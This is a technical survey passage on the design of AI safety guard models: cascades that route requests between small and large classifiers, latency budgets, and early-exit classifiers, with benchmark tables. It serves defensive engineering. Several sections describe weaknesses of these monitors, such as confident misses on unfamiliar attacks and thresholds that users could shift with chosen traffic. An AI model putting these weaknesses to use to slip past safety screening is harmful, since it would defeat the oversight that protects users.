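Calibration helps a confidence threshold transfer to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) chose a threshold at which a small guard model would classify at least 80% of development examples without the larger model. On new test sets, a version trained for calibration classified about three-quarters on its own, while one without that training classified only about two-fifths.

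### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated probability describes how often the small model is right. The value of escalating also depends on how often the large model is right on the same kind of request. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule escalates a request x when

P(large model right | x) − P(small model right | x) > c

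where c is the cost of running the large model, expressed in units of error. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time on each of two kinds of request, and reports exactly that confidence. If the large model is right on 95% of the first kind and 55% of the second, escalation helps with the first and does harm with the second. The small model's entropy is the same for both, so no threshold on it can separate them.

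By this rule, confidence alone is enough if it ranks requests in the same order as the difference between the two models, as it does, for instance, when the large model is equally reliable on every request. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence can fail when the large model is good at only some kinds of input, when labels are noisy, or when the data changes after training. On WildGuardMix, the 8B model also misjudges 95 of the 184 items that the 1B model misjudges, so even a rule that escalated exactly those 184 items would waste 95 calls.

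*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from a cascade that looks for high-stakes conversations, with an activation probe as the first stage and a 27-billion-parameter language model as the second. The probe correctly scored a routine wrist scan report as low-stakes, but it was uncertain enough that an uncertainty rule escalated the report, and the larger model got it wrong. The probe also misjudged a conversation about damaging someone's car, but it was confident, so the rule didn't escalate the conversation to the larger model, which would have judged it correctly. A second probe, trained to predict the benefit of escalation, correctly kept the scan report at the first stage and escalated the car conversation.

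That second probe learns to predict how much more probability the larger model gives to the correct answer than the first probe does. Unlike SafeRoute's label, this graded target is negative when escalation would make the prediction worse. Pona and colleagues compared it with a yes-or-no target equivalent to SafeRoute's, at an escalation rate of 50%. Accuracy was similar with the strong second stage, but the graded target improved it by 3.8 points with a weak second stage that was often worse than the first probe.

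Uncertainty can still be a good enough signal for routing. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that a cascade that used calibrated confidence to route requests from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter guard model came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. A learned router has to improve on that result to justify the additional training.

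### Accuracy and time on six test sets

The table gives F1 for detecting harm and the time to process a whole test set in batches of eight on one NVIDIA A100. ToxicChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and XSTest contains many safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Test set | 1B alone | 8B alone | Entropy rule | SafeRoute | Time, entropy rule | Time, SafeRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
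| WildGuardMix | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.731 | – | – |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 30.9 s | 25.2 s |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 94.1 s | 75.3 s |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 52.3 s | 43.8 s |
| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 9.1 s | 6.7 s |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 29.1 s | 26.3 s |

SafeRoute scored higher than the 8B model on four test sets and lower on two, XSTest and OpenAI's benchmark. On XSTest, it missed about one more harmful request and raised about one more false alarm. The loss on OpenAI's benchmark was larger and came entirely from false alarms. SafeRoute caught about 23 more harmful items there than the 8B model did, but wrongly flagged about 69 more benign ones. The 1B model is prone to false alarms, which remain unless the router sends those items to the 8B model.

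SafeRoute took about half as long as the 8B model on the three sets where the comparison is most direct: 25.2 seconds against 50.8 on the WildGuardMix prompts, 75.3 against 149.3 on ToxicChat, and 26.3 against 53.5 on HarmBench. The 1B model alone takes more than a fifth of the 8B model's time, which limits the possible saving however good the router is. These times cover whole test sets, so they do not show the longer wait for an escalated request.

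SafeRoute's advantage over the entropy rule is smaller than you would expect from the routing scores. It took 10% to 26% less time on the five sets with times in the table, and its F1 was higher on five of the six sets, by at most 0.047.

Results also depend on which models are paired. With IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the large model, SafeRoute processed WildGuardMix in 55.1 seconds, compared with 171.7 seconds for the large model alone. It did worse than the large model on ToxicChat and OpenAI's benchmark but better on XSTest.

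### What the risk bound leaves open

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how far a router can fall short of the perfect one:

R(router) ≤ R(perfect) + M √P(I ≠ t)

R is the average cross-entropy loss of the verdicts, I is the router's choice (1 for the large model), and t is the label defined above. M is the root mean square difference between the two models' losses. The extra loss from imperfect routing is at most M times the square root of the share of requests that the router sends to the wrong model.

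The bound does not limit that share or guarantee any level of recall or escalation rate. Lee and colleagues argue that the share shrinks with more training data, but this works only if the small model's activations contain enough information to predict t. The bound also cannot rank routers reliably. On WildGuardMix, a rule that never escalates misroutes 5.27% of items, while SafeRoute, judging by its scores, misroutes at least 7%. The bound is therefore tighter for the rule that never escalates, although SafeRoute detects harm better.

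Pona and colleagues offer a more practical guarantee. They accept only thresholds that pass a statistical test on held-out labeled data, which can limit either the escalation rate or the error rate. In one experiment they required an accuracy of at least 80% with 90% confidence. Over 500 random splits of the data, their method missed the target in 5.6% of trials, while choosing a threshold by its observed error alone missed it in 43.6%. However, their method had a higher average escalation rate, 45.2% compared with 20.8%, and in a third of trials no threshold passed. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the held-out data.

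### How much better routers could become

Research on routing ordinary questions between language models suggests that large improvements will be hard. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best were nearly tied, but still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect router. A simple method that looks up similar past questions did about as well as any. Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are better on average, and much less about which model will answer a particular question correctly. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average.

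Most of those routers read only the question. Lu and colleagues suggest that progress may require evidence of how a model handles the question, such as a partial answer. SafeRoute already gets some of this evidence from the small model's activations, and its routing got much worse when features from a separate text encoder replaced them. It has no such evidence from the large model. Lee and colleagues improved accuracy by also giving the router the large model's internal representations, but this made the system slower than running the large model on every request.

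## Screening within a fixed time limit

A cascade can save compute and still be slower than its own second stage. With stage times T1 and T2 and escalation rate e, it saves time only if

T1 < (1 − e)·T2

GuardChain failed this test because its first classifier took twice as long as its second. Some neural guard models now return a verdict in under 30 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for a first stage. COGNIT-Guard, a cascade from 2026, was slower on average than its second stage alone. GLiGuard, also from 2026, screens everything with one small model instead of a cascade.

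### COGNIT-Guard's decision rule

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter that checks each prompt before the guarded model starts processing it, with a typical time limit of under 50 milliseconds. The first stage runs on a CPU and, like GuardChain's, combines TF-IDF values with gradient-boosted trees. The second stage is a 322-million-parameter encoder that runs on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a chip built for neural networks. The encoder processes the whole text in one pass, and a final layer computes the probability that the prompt is harmful.

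The cascade compares the CPU classifier's confidence c(x), the larger of its two class probabilities, with a threshold θ:

- c(x) ≥ θ: keep the CPU classifier's verdict, whether benign or harmful
- c(x) < θ: use the encoder's verdict

At θ = 0.70, the encoder receives the prompts to which the CPU classifier gives a probability of harm between 0.30 and 0.70. Chen chooses θ on validation data by minimizing

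average of [error + γ × false positive], with mean latency ≤ time limit

Here "error" is 1 for any wrong verdict and "false positive" is 1 for a benign prompt that the system flags. Because γ is greater than 1, a false positive counts more than twice as much as a missed violation. Chen weights the errors this way to protect people who ask legitimate legal questions. The time limit applies only to the mean, so a threshold can satisfy it even if many requests exceed it.

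Calibration matters most in the first stage because that stage's confidence determines what is escalated. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for the CPU classifier, compared with 1 for the encoder.

### Why the cascade was slower than its second stage

Chen reports three latency figures, which describe different things:

| Configuration | Share sent to the encoder | Mean | 95th percentile |
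|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, computed offline (θ = 0.80) | 33.7% | 14.27 ms | 21.83 ms |
| Encoder alone | 100% | 21.77 ms | 23.44 ms |
| Cascade, live and serial (θ = 0.70) | 5.4% | 41.63 ms | 76.25 ms |

The offline figure assumes the CPU classifier's input values are ready in advance, so the first stage takes only 10.50 milliseconds. It also appears to leave out the first stage's time for escalated prompts. Averaging 10.50 milliseconds for 66.3% of prompts and 21.76 for the rest gives almost exactly the reported 14.27. But an escalated prompt goes through both stages, so by Chen's latency formula the mean would be 17.8 milliseconds. At θ = 0.90, the same correction raises the mean from 17.4 to 23.8 milliseconds, which is already slower than the encoder alone.

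In live use, the first stage must split each new prompt into words and compare it with a stored collection of texts before the trees can score it, which raises its average time to 38.91 milliseconds. The encoder takes only 21.77, so the cascade would have been slower than the encoder alone even if it had escalated nothing. Of the 130 live requests, 123 (94.6%) never reached the encoder. The other seven averaged 89.48 milliseconds: 38.91 in the first stage, 28.80 in transit to the encoder and 21.77 in the encoder.

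The encoder's own figure seems to omit the 28.80 milliseconds of transit, which makes it look somewhat faster than it is. If every request incurred that delay, the encoder alone would take about 50.6 milliseconds, and the cascade would save 9 milliseconds. However, most of the transit time is communication between programs on the same machine, and copying the data onto the chip takes only 0.82 milliseconds. An operator who removed this overhead would get faster screening without the first stage. But the cascade cuts the Ascend chip's work by about 95%, which could matter if the chip is expensive or busy.

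The first stage did not improve overall accuracy either. On 635 prompts, the encoder alone made seven errors, one of them a false positive. The offline cascade at θ = 0.80 made nine, all of them missed violations.

### Mean and tail latency

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish. In a cascade, it depends heavily on the escalation rate. If the cascade escalates fewer than 5% of requests, the 95th percentile is usually the time for the first stage alone. Above 5%, it usually includes both stages. COGNIT-Guard's live escalation rate was 5.4%. Its mean time met the typical 50-millisecond limit, but its 95th percentile was 76.25 milliseconds.

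With only 130 requests, that percentile depends on the few slowest, and one or two fewer escalations could have lowered it considerably. The accuracy figures are just as uncertain. The live cascade judged 129 of the 130 requests correctly and flagged none of the 48 benign ones, but a system with a true false-positive rate of 6% would also flag none of 48 about one time in twenty. In the larger offline test, the false-positive rate at the same threshold was 2.52%.

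Delays add up when an agent needs many checks. NVIDIA (2026) estimates that checking every message, model call and tool call could require tens or hundreds of decisions in one session. A hundred checks in a row would take 4.2 seconds at the live cascade's mean latency and 2.2 seconds at the encoder's. More checks also make a session more likely to include a slow one. If 5% of checks are slow, independently of each other, a session with 20 checks has a 64% chance of at least one slow check.

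A single model's latency can also have a long tail. NVIDIA reports that its Groq 3 LPX hardware, which follows a schedule fixed in advance, keeps 95th-percentile latency within 2% of the median. For a 31-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA measured a median 11 times lower than on the comparison hardware and a 95th percentile 26 times lower. These figures imply that the comparison system's 95th percentile was about 2.4 times its median. NVIDIA sells the faster hardware, so the size of its advantage needs independent confirmation.

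### Legal questions and the cost of specializing

Chen trained the encoder mainly to stop flagging legitimate questions that contain alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. Before training, the encoder flagged 85 of 238 such questions (35.7%). After training, it flagged one (0.4%), while the CPU classifier flagged 14 (5.9%). The encoder's false-negative rate on the same test also fell, from 15.4% to 1.6%, so it had not simply become more permissive.

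Training on legal questions made the encoder worse at general safety, which Chen measured on 2,100 questions from a Chinese safety benchmark. The recall in the last column is calculated from the reported counts.

| Encoder | False positives, legal questions | Accuracy, general safety | Recall, general safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.71% | 60.33% | 30% |
| Trained on legal data | 0.42% | 56.81% | 24% |
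| Trained on legal and general data | 0.42% | 65.05% | 34% |

Adding 458 general examples, about a sixth of the training data, more than recovered the lost accuracy. But 1,406 of the 2,100 questions are safe, so labeling every question safe would score 67%, higher than any version of the encoder. The CPU classifier was no better than chance, flagging 38% of the safe questions and 36% of the unsafe ones. The benchmark's questions were originally multiple-choice, and Chen's conversion to safe-or-unsafe labels may explain some of the poor results. Even so, these results don't support using COGNIT-Guard as a general safety filter.

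### One pass instead of a written verdict

Most guard models are decoders, the type of network that writes text one token at a time. A decoder reads the prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its verdict. Every further token needs another pass, which cannot start until the previous token exists. For a verdict of n tokens,

decoder time ≈ reading time + (n − 1) × time per token

An encoder needs only the reading pass. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters to answer several questions at once. The input lists the questions and their possible labels, followed by the text to check. The encoder can use every token when it computes the numbers at each label's position, so those numbers reflect both the label and the text. A small network then turns them into a score for the label. The same pass can classify the prompt and the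 reply, detect a refusal, and assign labels from 14 categories of harm and 11 of jailbreak.

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with larger guard models on five sets of prompts and four sets of replies, and timed some of the models on one NVIDIA A100. The times are medians, measured one text at a time.

| Guard model | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Time, 64 tokens | Time, 1,024 tokens |
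|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | – | – | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | – | – |

The length of the verdict has a large effect on screening time. ShieldGemma is the largest model timed, but it answers with a single yes or no, and on short texts it was five times faster than either version of Qwen3Guard. The two versions of Qwen3Guard took almost the same time, although one has twice as many parameters. On longer texts, processing the input takes up more of the total time, and GLiGuard's speed advantage over the 8-billion-parameter model falls from 16.6 times to 6.6 times.

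The lead would probably be smaller still against a well-optimized decoder, because Zaratiana and colleagues ran the larger models through a general-purpose library rather than software built for serving many users. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test, another 4-billion-parameter model took less than a tenth as long, though that test used a newer chip and left out the time spent reading the input. The setup may also have had a problem, since the smaller Qwen3Guard processed about 2.3 texts per second whether it received one or 16 at a time, while the larger one sped up from 2.5 to 19.

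GLiGuard took 43 milliseconds to screen texts of 512 tokens, so it would meet a 50-millisecond limit up to that length, but it would exceed the limit at 1,024 tokens. A fast first stage could reduce its average time. If a 3.4-millisecond classifier, like the SVM in GuardChain's study, escalated 10% of texts to GLiGuard, a short text would take about 6 milliseconds on average instead of 26. Few users would notice the 20 milliseconds saved, and the system would miss every attack that the SVM confidently cleared.

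GLiGuard is weak on harmless text that sounds dangerous, which its average scores don't show. On replies from XSTest, which tests for this, its F1 was 74.3, against 94.7 for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues found that it reacts to trigger words, such as "burn it down" used as a figure of speech. Its decision rule adds to the false alarms by flagging a text if either the safety label or any harm category indicates a problem. Compared with using the safety label alone, this rule raised average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7 but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 73.0 to 69.0.

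### How current guard models compare

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares many guard models on the same tests, whereas developers usually test their own models against rivals under conditions they choose themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The comparison includes Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

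Each model classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, which stops ToxicChat from dominating. However, F1 still depends on how common harm is in each set. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest.

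Artificial Analysis therefore also reports recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of safe prompts that a model allows, or one minus the false-positive rate. It found that some models catch more harm but also block more safe prompts, and concluded that no single guard is best for every product. A children's service might accept more false alarms to miss less harm, while a creative writing tool might accept more misses to block fewer safe prompts.

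Larger guard models are not reliably better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard had the highest recall, 84%, while larger models, including a 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, missed up to 75% of unsafe content. The study treats recall as the critical measure, but recall does not measure false alarms, so it is not enough by itself to choose a model.

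Writing out reasoning before a verdict takes more time and does not always help. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation for a 4-billion-parameter guard model, reports scores with and without reasoning on tests of custom policies. In one test, reasoning raised the score for tax rules from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered it for general safety from 0.91 to 0.86. In another, it raised the score for game development from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it for film production from 0.86 to 0.73.

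Artificial Analysis measured latency on 450 of the prompts, sent one at a time. It ran every model except OpenAI's moderation service on similar current NVIDIA hardware. It had to reach that service through OpenAI's own servers. The average times for most models are therefore comparable, but sending one request at a time does not show how long requests wait when a server is busy.

### Checking before or alongside the guarded model

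How much of a check's delay the user notices depends on where the operator places it. In serial placement, the guarded model starts only after the check has cleared the prompt. In parallel placement, both start together, and the system holds back the reply until the check finishes. The wait for the first token of the reply is then

- serial: check time + model time
- parallel: the longer of the two

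Suppose the guarded model takes 300 milliseconds to produce its first token. If the check runs before the model starts, COGNIT-Guard's live cascade would raise the average wait to about 342 milliseconds, and its encoder alone would raise it to 322. If the check and the model run in parallel, the wait would be 300 milliseconds with either, even for the requests that took 89 milliseconds to check. A parallel check would add to the wait only if it took longer than the model takes to produce its first token, so an operator using parallel placement should look at the slowest checks more than at the mean.

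Running the check in parallel with the guarded model wastes the model's work on any prompt that the check then blocks. The waste is small when harmful requests are rare, but a serial check avoids it entirely. Parallel checking also requires that the system can withhold the model's output until the check finishes. The system can hold back text, but it cannot always undo an agent's action, so a check on a tool call has to finish before the tool runs.

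The delay from checking replies is harder to hide from users. Artificial Analysis points out that these checks may require the system to hold back generated text. Checking the reply in batches, instead of only once at the end, shortens the wait for the first text but requires several checks per reply. The text can pause whenever a check takes longer than the guarded model needs to write the next batch.

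## Stopping early inside a single classifier

GLiGuard runs every layer of its encoder on every text, even when the text is easy to classify. An early-exit classifier can stop partway. Some stop after a few layers of a neural network, and others after a few terms of a polynomial computed from the guarded model's activations. Layer exits could save a lot of computation, but there seem to be no published tests of them on safety traffic. Polynomial exits work on harmful prompts, but the classifier is so small that stopping early saves almost no computation.

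### Exit heads and the confidence test

Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and normally only the last layer's numbers produce an answer. To stop sooner, the network needs an exit head, a small classifier that computes probabilities from the numbers at an intermediate layer. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added such heads to image classifiers and trained all the exits together by minimizing

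w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N

where Lₙ is the classification error at exit n, measured by cross-entropy, and wₙ is the weight given to that exit. Joint training pushes the early layers to compute numbers that are already useful for an answer. Giving the early exits more weight also made the later ones more accurate.

In use, the network computes the entropy of its probabilities at each exit:

- entropy below the exit's threshold Tₙ: return the answer and stop
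- otherwise: continue to the next exit

The last exit classifies every input that reaches it. The table gives results for three networks, timed on a GPU. LeNet classified handwritten digits, and the other two classified small photographs.

| Network | Share leaving at each exit | Accuracy without early exits | Accuracy with early exits | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 94%, 6% | 99.20% | 99.25% | 4.7× |
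| AlexNet | 66%, 25%, 9% | 78.38% | 79.19% | 2.4× |
| ResNet-110 | 42%, 14%, 45% | 80.70% | 79.17% | 1.9× |

Raising the entropy threshold lets more inputs exit early, which saves time but usually lowers accuracy. ResNet had the smallest speedup because 45% of its images still ran through all 110 layers. This would limit the speedup to about 2.2 times even if the other images took no time.

For a network of L layers with a single exit after layer m, where a share q of inputs continues,

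average layers = m + q(L − m)

An input that continues pays only for the remaining layers, so a badly placed exit wastes little more than the cost of its head.

These speedups apply to one image at a time. Teerapittayanon and colleagues point out that larger batches reduce the benefit, because every input in a batch must exit before the next batch can start. If 5% of requests need all the layers, a batch of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 96% chance. A busy screening service would want large batches, so it could lose most of the saving unless its software regroups the requests that continue.

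### Why middle layers can be enough

Exiting early makes sense only if a middle layer already carries the information needed for a safety label. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, tested this with Layer Enhanced Classification, which cuts a language model off after a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier on that layer's output. The table gives the best F1 at three layer depths for classifying messages as safe or unsafe.

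| Model | Shallow cut | Best cut | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.95 (5 layers) | 0.95 (12) | 0.95 (24) |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.94 (4) | 0.96 (7) | 0.94 (16) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.95 (9) | 0.96 (12) | 0.94 (32) |

Sawtell and colleagues suggest that the upper layers mainly help predict the next word, which a classifier does not need to do. However, their test was probably too easy to show how many layers safety screening needs. All the unsafe messages came from one public collection and all the safe ones from another, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the source. On a separate test for prompt injection, a single layer of Qwen was enough for an F1 of 0.96.

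Later work on agents supports the main finding. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fitted a probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B to detect harmful sequences of agent actions. Macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. A stronger classifier that combines several layers scored 85.3 when the model stopped at layer 22 and 86.2 with all the layers, so skipping more than a third of the layers lowered the score by about one point.

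In both studies, the classifier stops at the same layer for every input. A fixed exit is simpler than a confidence test, works well with batches, and lets an operator delete the unused layers. An exit that depends on the input is worth adding only if it performs better than a fixed one.

A classifier may be able to stop early on easier prompts, because harder ones seem to need more depth. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) separated prompts about weapons and violence from benign ones in eight models without training a classifier. AUROC reached 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. When the benign prompts contained violent wording, as in "kill a runaway process", AUROC reached 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the models and 0.79 in the eighth within the first 19% of the layers.

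### Early exit in a 28-layer encoder

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compares early exits with fixed cuts in Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability in one pass. Khan and Tiwari attached Laya's final head to earlier layers, for which it had never been trained, rather than training separate exit heads.

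None of the tasks concerns safety. The 1,221 familiar items use the same answer options as in training and cover subjects such as support tickets, sentiment, hardware faults, topics and urgency. Another 273 items ask about human resources with new answer options, and 800 come from public benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense. The main measure is the share of changed decisions, meaning those that differ from the full model's. A changed decision is not necessarily wrong, since the full model was right on only 37% of the public questions.

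For each early-exit design, Khan and Tiwari chose the confidence threshold that used the fewest layers while changing at most 1% of decisions on the familiar items. They then applied the same threshold to the other items. Each cell gives the average number of layers used and the share of decisions changed.

| Method | Familiar | New options | Public questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop after 22 layers | 22.0; 0.9% | 22.0; 0.0% | 22.0; 9.1% |
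| Always stop after 20 layers | 20.0; 2.5% | 20.0; 2.2% | 20.0; 24.2% |
| Exit at 20, raw confidence | 23.0; 0.7% | 28.0; 0.0% | 28.0; 0.0% |
| Exit at 20, recalibrated | 20.4; 0.8% | 21.3; 0.0% | 26.3; 0.0% |
| Exits at every layer from 14 to 27, raw confidence | 22.8; 0.7% | 24.5; 0.0% | 27.0; 0.0% |
| Exits at every layer from 14 to 27, recalibrated | 26.4; 0.8% | 27.7; 0.0% | 28.0; 0.0% |

Early exit based on raw confidence used more layers on familiar items than a fixed stop at layer 22. The probabilities at layer 20 were almost flat. The top answer's probability averaged 36% on familiar items and 27% on the public questions, where an even split across the four options would give 25%. Few of the public questions could reach the threshold of 0.36, and the new items, with 12 options each, could not reach it either. All of them ran through the full model.

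Temperature scaling spread the probabilities out and lowered the average to 20.4 layers. By the formula above, about 5% of familiar items continued past layer 20, compared with 16% of the items with new options and 79% of the public questions. On familiar items, early exit therefore uses 7% fewer layers than the fixed cut at 22. The larger benefit is on unfamiliar questions. A fixed cut at 20 layers changed almost a quarter of the decisions on these questions, while early exit changed none because it ran most of them through the full model.

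Recalibrating a safety classifier with one exit and two possible verdicts would do no more than moving its threshold, as in the SafeRoute comparison. Recalibration probably helped Laya because its questions have between two and 12 options, which makes raw confidences hard to compare across questions.

Adding more exits made the recalibrated version worse, probably because the shallowest exits were confidently wrong. Laya changed 44% of familiar decisions when cut to 16 layers, and temperature scaling did not fix its calibration at that depth. An item leaves at the first exit that passes the test, and all exits shared one threshold, so that threshold had to rise to 1.00 to stop items from leaving at the bad exits. Setting a separate threshold for each exit, as BranchyNet does, might avoid this.

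Confidence at layer 20 was also a poor predictor of disagreement with the full model, with an AUROC of 0.64 on familiar items and 0.78 on public questions. The gap between the full model's top two answers was a better predictor, at 0.90 and 0.81, but it is available only after all 28 layers have run. These figures may understate how well an early-exit classifier could work if its heads were trained for the purpose.

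Stopping early inside one classifier also avoids repeating work when an item needs more layers. Khan and Tiwari retrained a 16-layer version of Laya and used it as the first stage of a cascade, with the full model as the second. An escalated item then went through 16 + 28 = 44 layers. The cascade averaged 25.7 layers per item with 1% of decisions changed, which implies that it escalated about 35% of items. If those items could have continued from layer 16 instead of starting again, the average would have been about 20.

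All these figures count encoder layers, not time, and leave out the compute used by the heads. This omission hardly matters with one exit, because most items run the head only once, as they would with a fixed cut. But with exits at every layer from 14 to 27, an item that never exits early runs the head 15 times.

### Limiting the errors that early exits add

An operator can choose the threshold so that early exits add no more than a set amount of error. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, define the added error at a confidence threshold λ as

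G(λ) = average of (loss with early exits − loss of the full model)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, a G of 0.01 means one extra error per hundred requests. Without labels, the operator can treat the full model's verdict as correct, so G is the share of decisions that differ from the full model's.

The simplest approach is to measure G on n calibration examples and take the lowest λ that keeps it at or below a limit ε. A lucky sample can make this threshold look safer than it is. Jazbec and colleagues therefore require

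n/(n + 1) · measured G + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where B is the largest possible loss. Suppose that ε is 1% and B is 1. With 1,000 examples, early exits may change at most nine decisions instead of ten. With 100 examples they may change none, and with fewer than 99 no threshold that allows early exits can pass, so the full model has to run every time. The resulting limit holds on average over the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn. A stricter version holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for any one sample.

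The guarantee depends on two assumptions that may not hold in safety screening. The first, which the statistical test that Pona and colleagues use also requires, is that calibration examples resemble future traffic, but attackers can change that traffic. The second is that deeper exits are at least as accurate on average as shallower ones, but in several of the models above, the best layer for safety was in the middle.

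An operator can avoid the second problem by discarding every layer above the best one, or by using Learn then Test, a statistical procedure that does not need accuracy to rise with depth. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used Learn then Test because the risk in its experiments did not change steadily with the threshold. The procedure still requires calibration data that resemble future traffic.

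A limit on average error is also the wrong target when harm is rare. In the earlier worked example, 200 of a million requests are harmful. Early exits that missed all 200 would add only 0.02% to the error rate and still easily meet a 1% limit. The operator should apply the limit to harmful requests alone. A 1% limit then requires at least 99 harmful calibration examples, and with only 99, the early exits must not miss any that the full model catches. This limit covers only the misses that early exits add to the full model's own.

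*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adjusts the exit threshold during use to cope with changing traffic. A small trained network estimates how reliable each exit's confidence is. The system multiplies the confidence by this estimate and compares the result with the threshold to decide whether to stop. It tries different thresholds on incoming data and increasingly uses those that give a high combined score with few layers. It ran 1.7 to 2.1 times faster than the full model and lost less than 2% in performance on tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarization and image captioning. Because the system does not receive true labels during use, it depends on the reliability estimates staying accurate for new kinds of input. A safety filter using this method would also have to prevent users from shifting its threshold by sending it chosen traffic.

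### The missing evidence on safety traffic

No published work appears to measure confidence-based layer exits in a deployed safety filter. The safety studies by Sawtell and colleagues and in *Agent Safety From Within* use fixed cuts, and the exit experiments on Laya include no safety tasks. Wynn and colleagues come closest, since one of their nine tasks is detecting hate speech in tweets, but they used early exits to keep bad examples in the prompt from misleading the model, not to screen requests.

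It is therefore unknown how many harmful requests such a filter would clear with high confidence at a shallow layer, or how much time it would save on a busy server. GuardChain's results are a reason for caution, because it gave confident benign scores to most of the unfamiliar attacks it missed. Laya had low confidence on unfamiliar questions and passed them on, but a safety classifier might not.

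### Adding polynomial terms to a probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did test early exits on harmful prompts, with a much smaller classifier. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe and adds more complicated terms if the result is unclear. Its score after n terms is

sₙ = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

The sums run over k from 2 to n and over r from 1 to R. The list z holds the guarded model's activations at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. Each uₖᵣ is a list of learned weights, and each λₖᵣ is a learned coefficient. With n = 1, the formula is the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues used terms up to the fifth degree, with R = 64.

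The higher terms let the classifier respond to combinations of activations. For two activations and u = (a, c), the second-degree term contains

(az₁ + cz₂)² = a²z₁² + 2ac·z₁z₂ + c²z₂²

The product z₁z₂ is large only when both activations are far from zero. A weighted sum of single activations cannot express this. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations in each vector, so giving every pair its own weight would take about 29 million weights. The compact form needs 344,128 parameters per degree.

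Training fits the polynomial one term at a time, starting with the linear probe. It freezes each term's weights before adding the next, and fits each new term so that the sum so far classifies prompts as well as possible. Each partial sum is therefore trained to work as a classifier on its own. When Oldfield and colleagues trained only the complete polynomial, its partial sums were unreliable.

After each term, the classifier converts the score to a probability and applies the two-threshold rule described earlier, with thresholds at τ and 1 − τ, where τ is between 0 and 0.5. If the probability falls between the thresholds, the classifier adds the next term instead of passing the input to a language model. If no partial sum gives a probability outside that range, the classifier uses the complete polynomial to make the decision.

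To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose there are two activations and τ = 0.1. The linear probe has b = −1 and w = (0.5, 0.4), and the second-degree term has a single component with u = (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.5.

| | Prompt A, z = (1, 2) | Prompt B, z = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | −1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | −1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −2.3 |
| Probability of harm | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Action | add the next term | stop and clear |
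| Second-degree term | 0.5 × 2² = 2 | 0.5 × (−2)² = 2, not computed |
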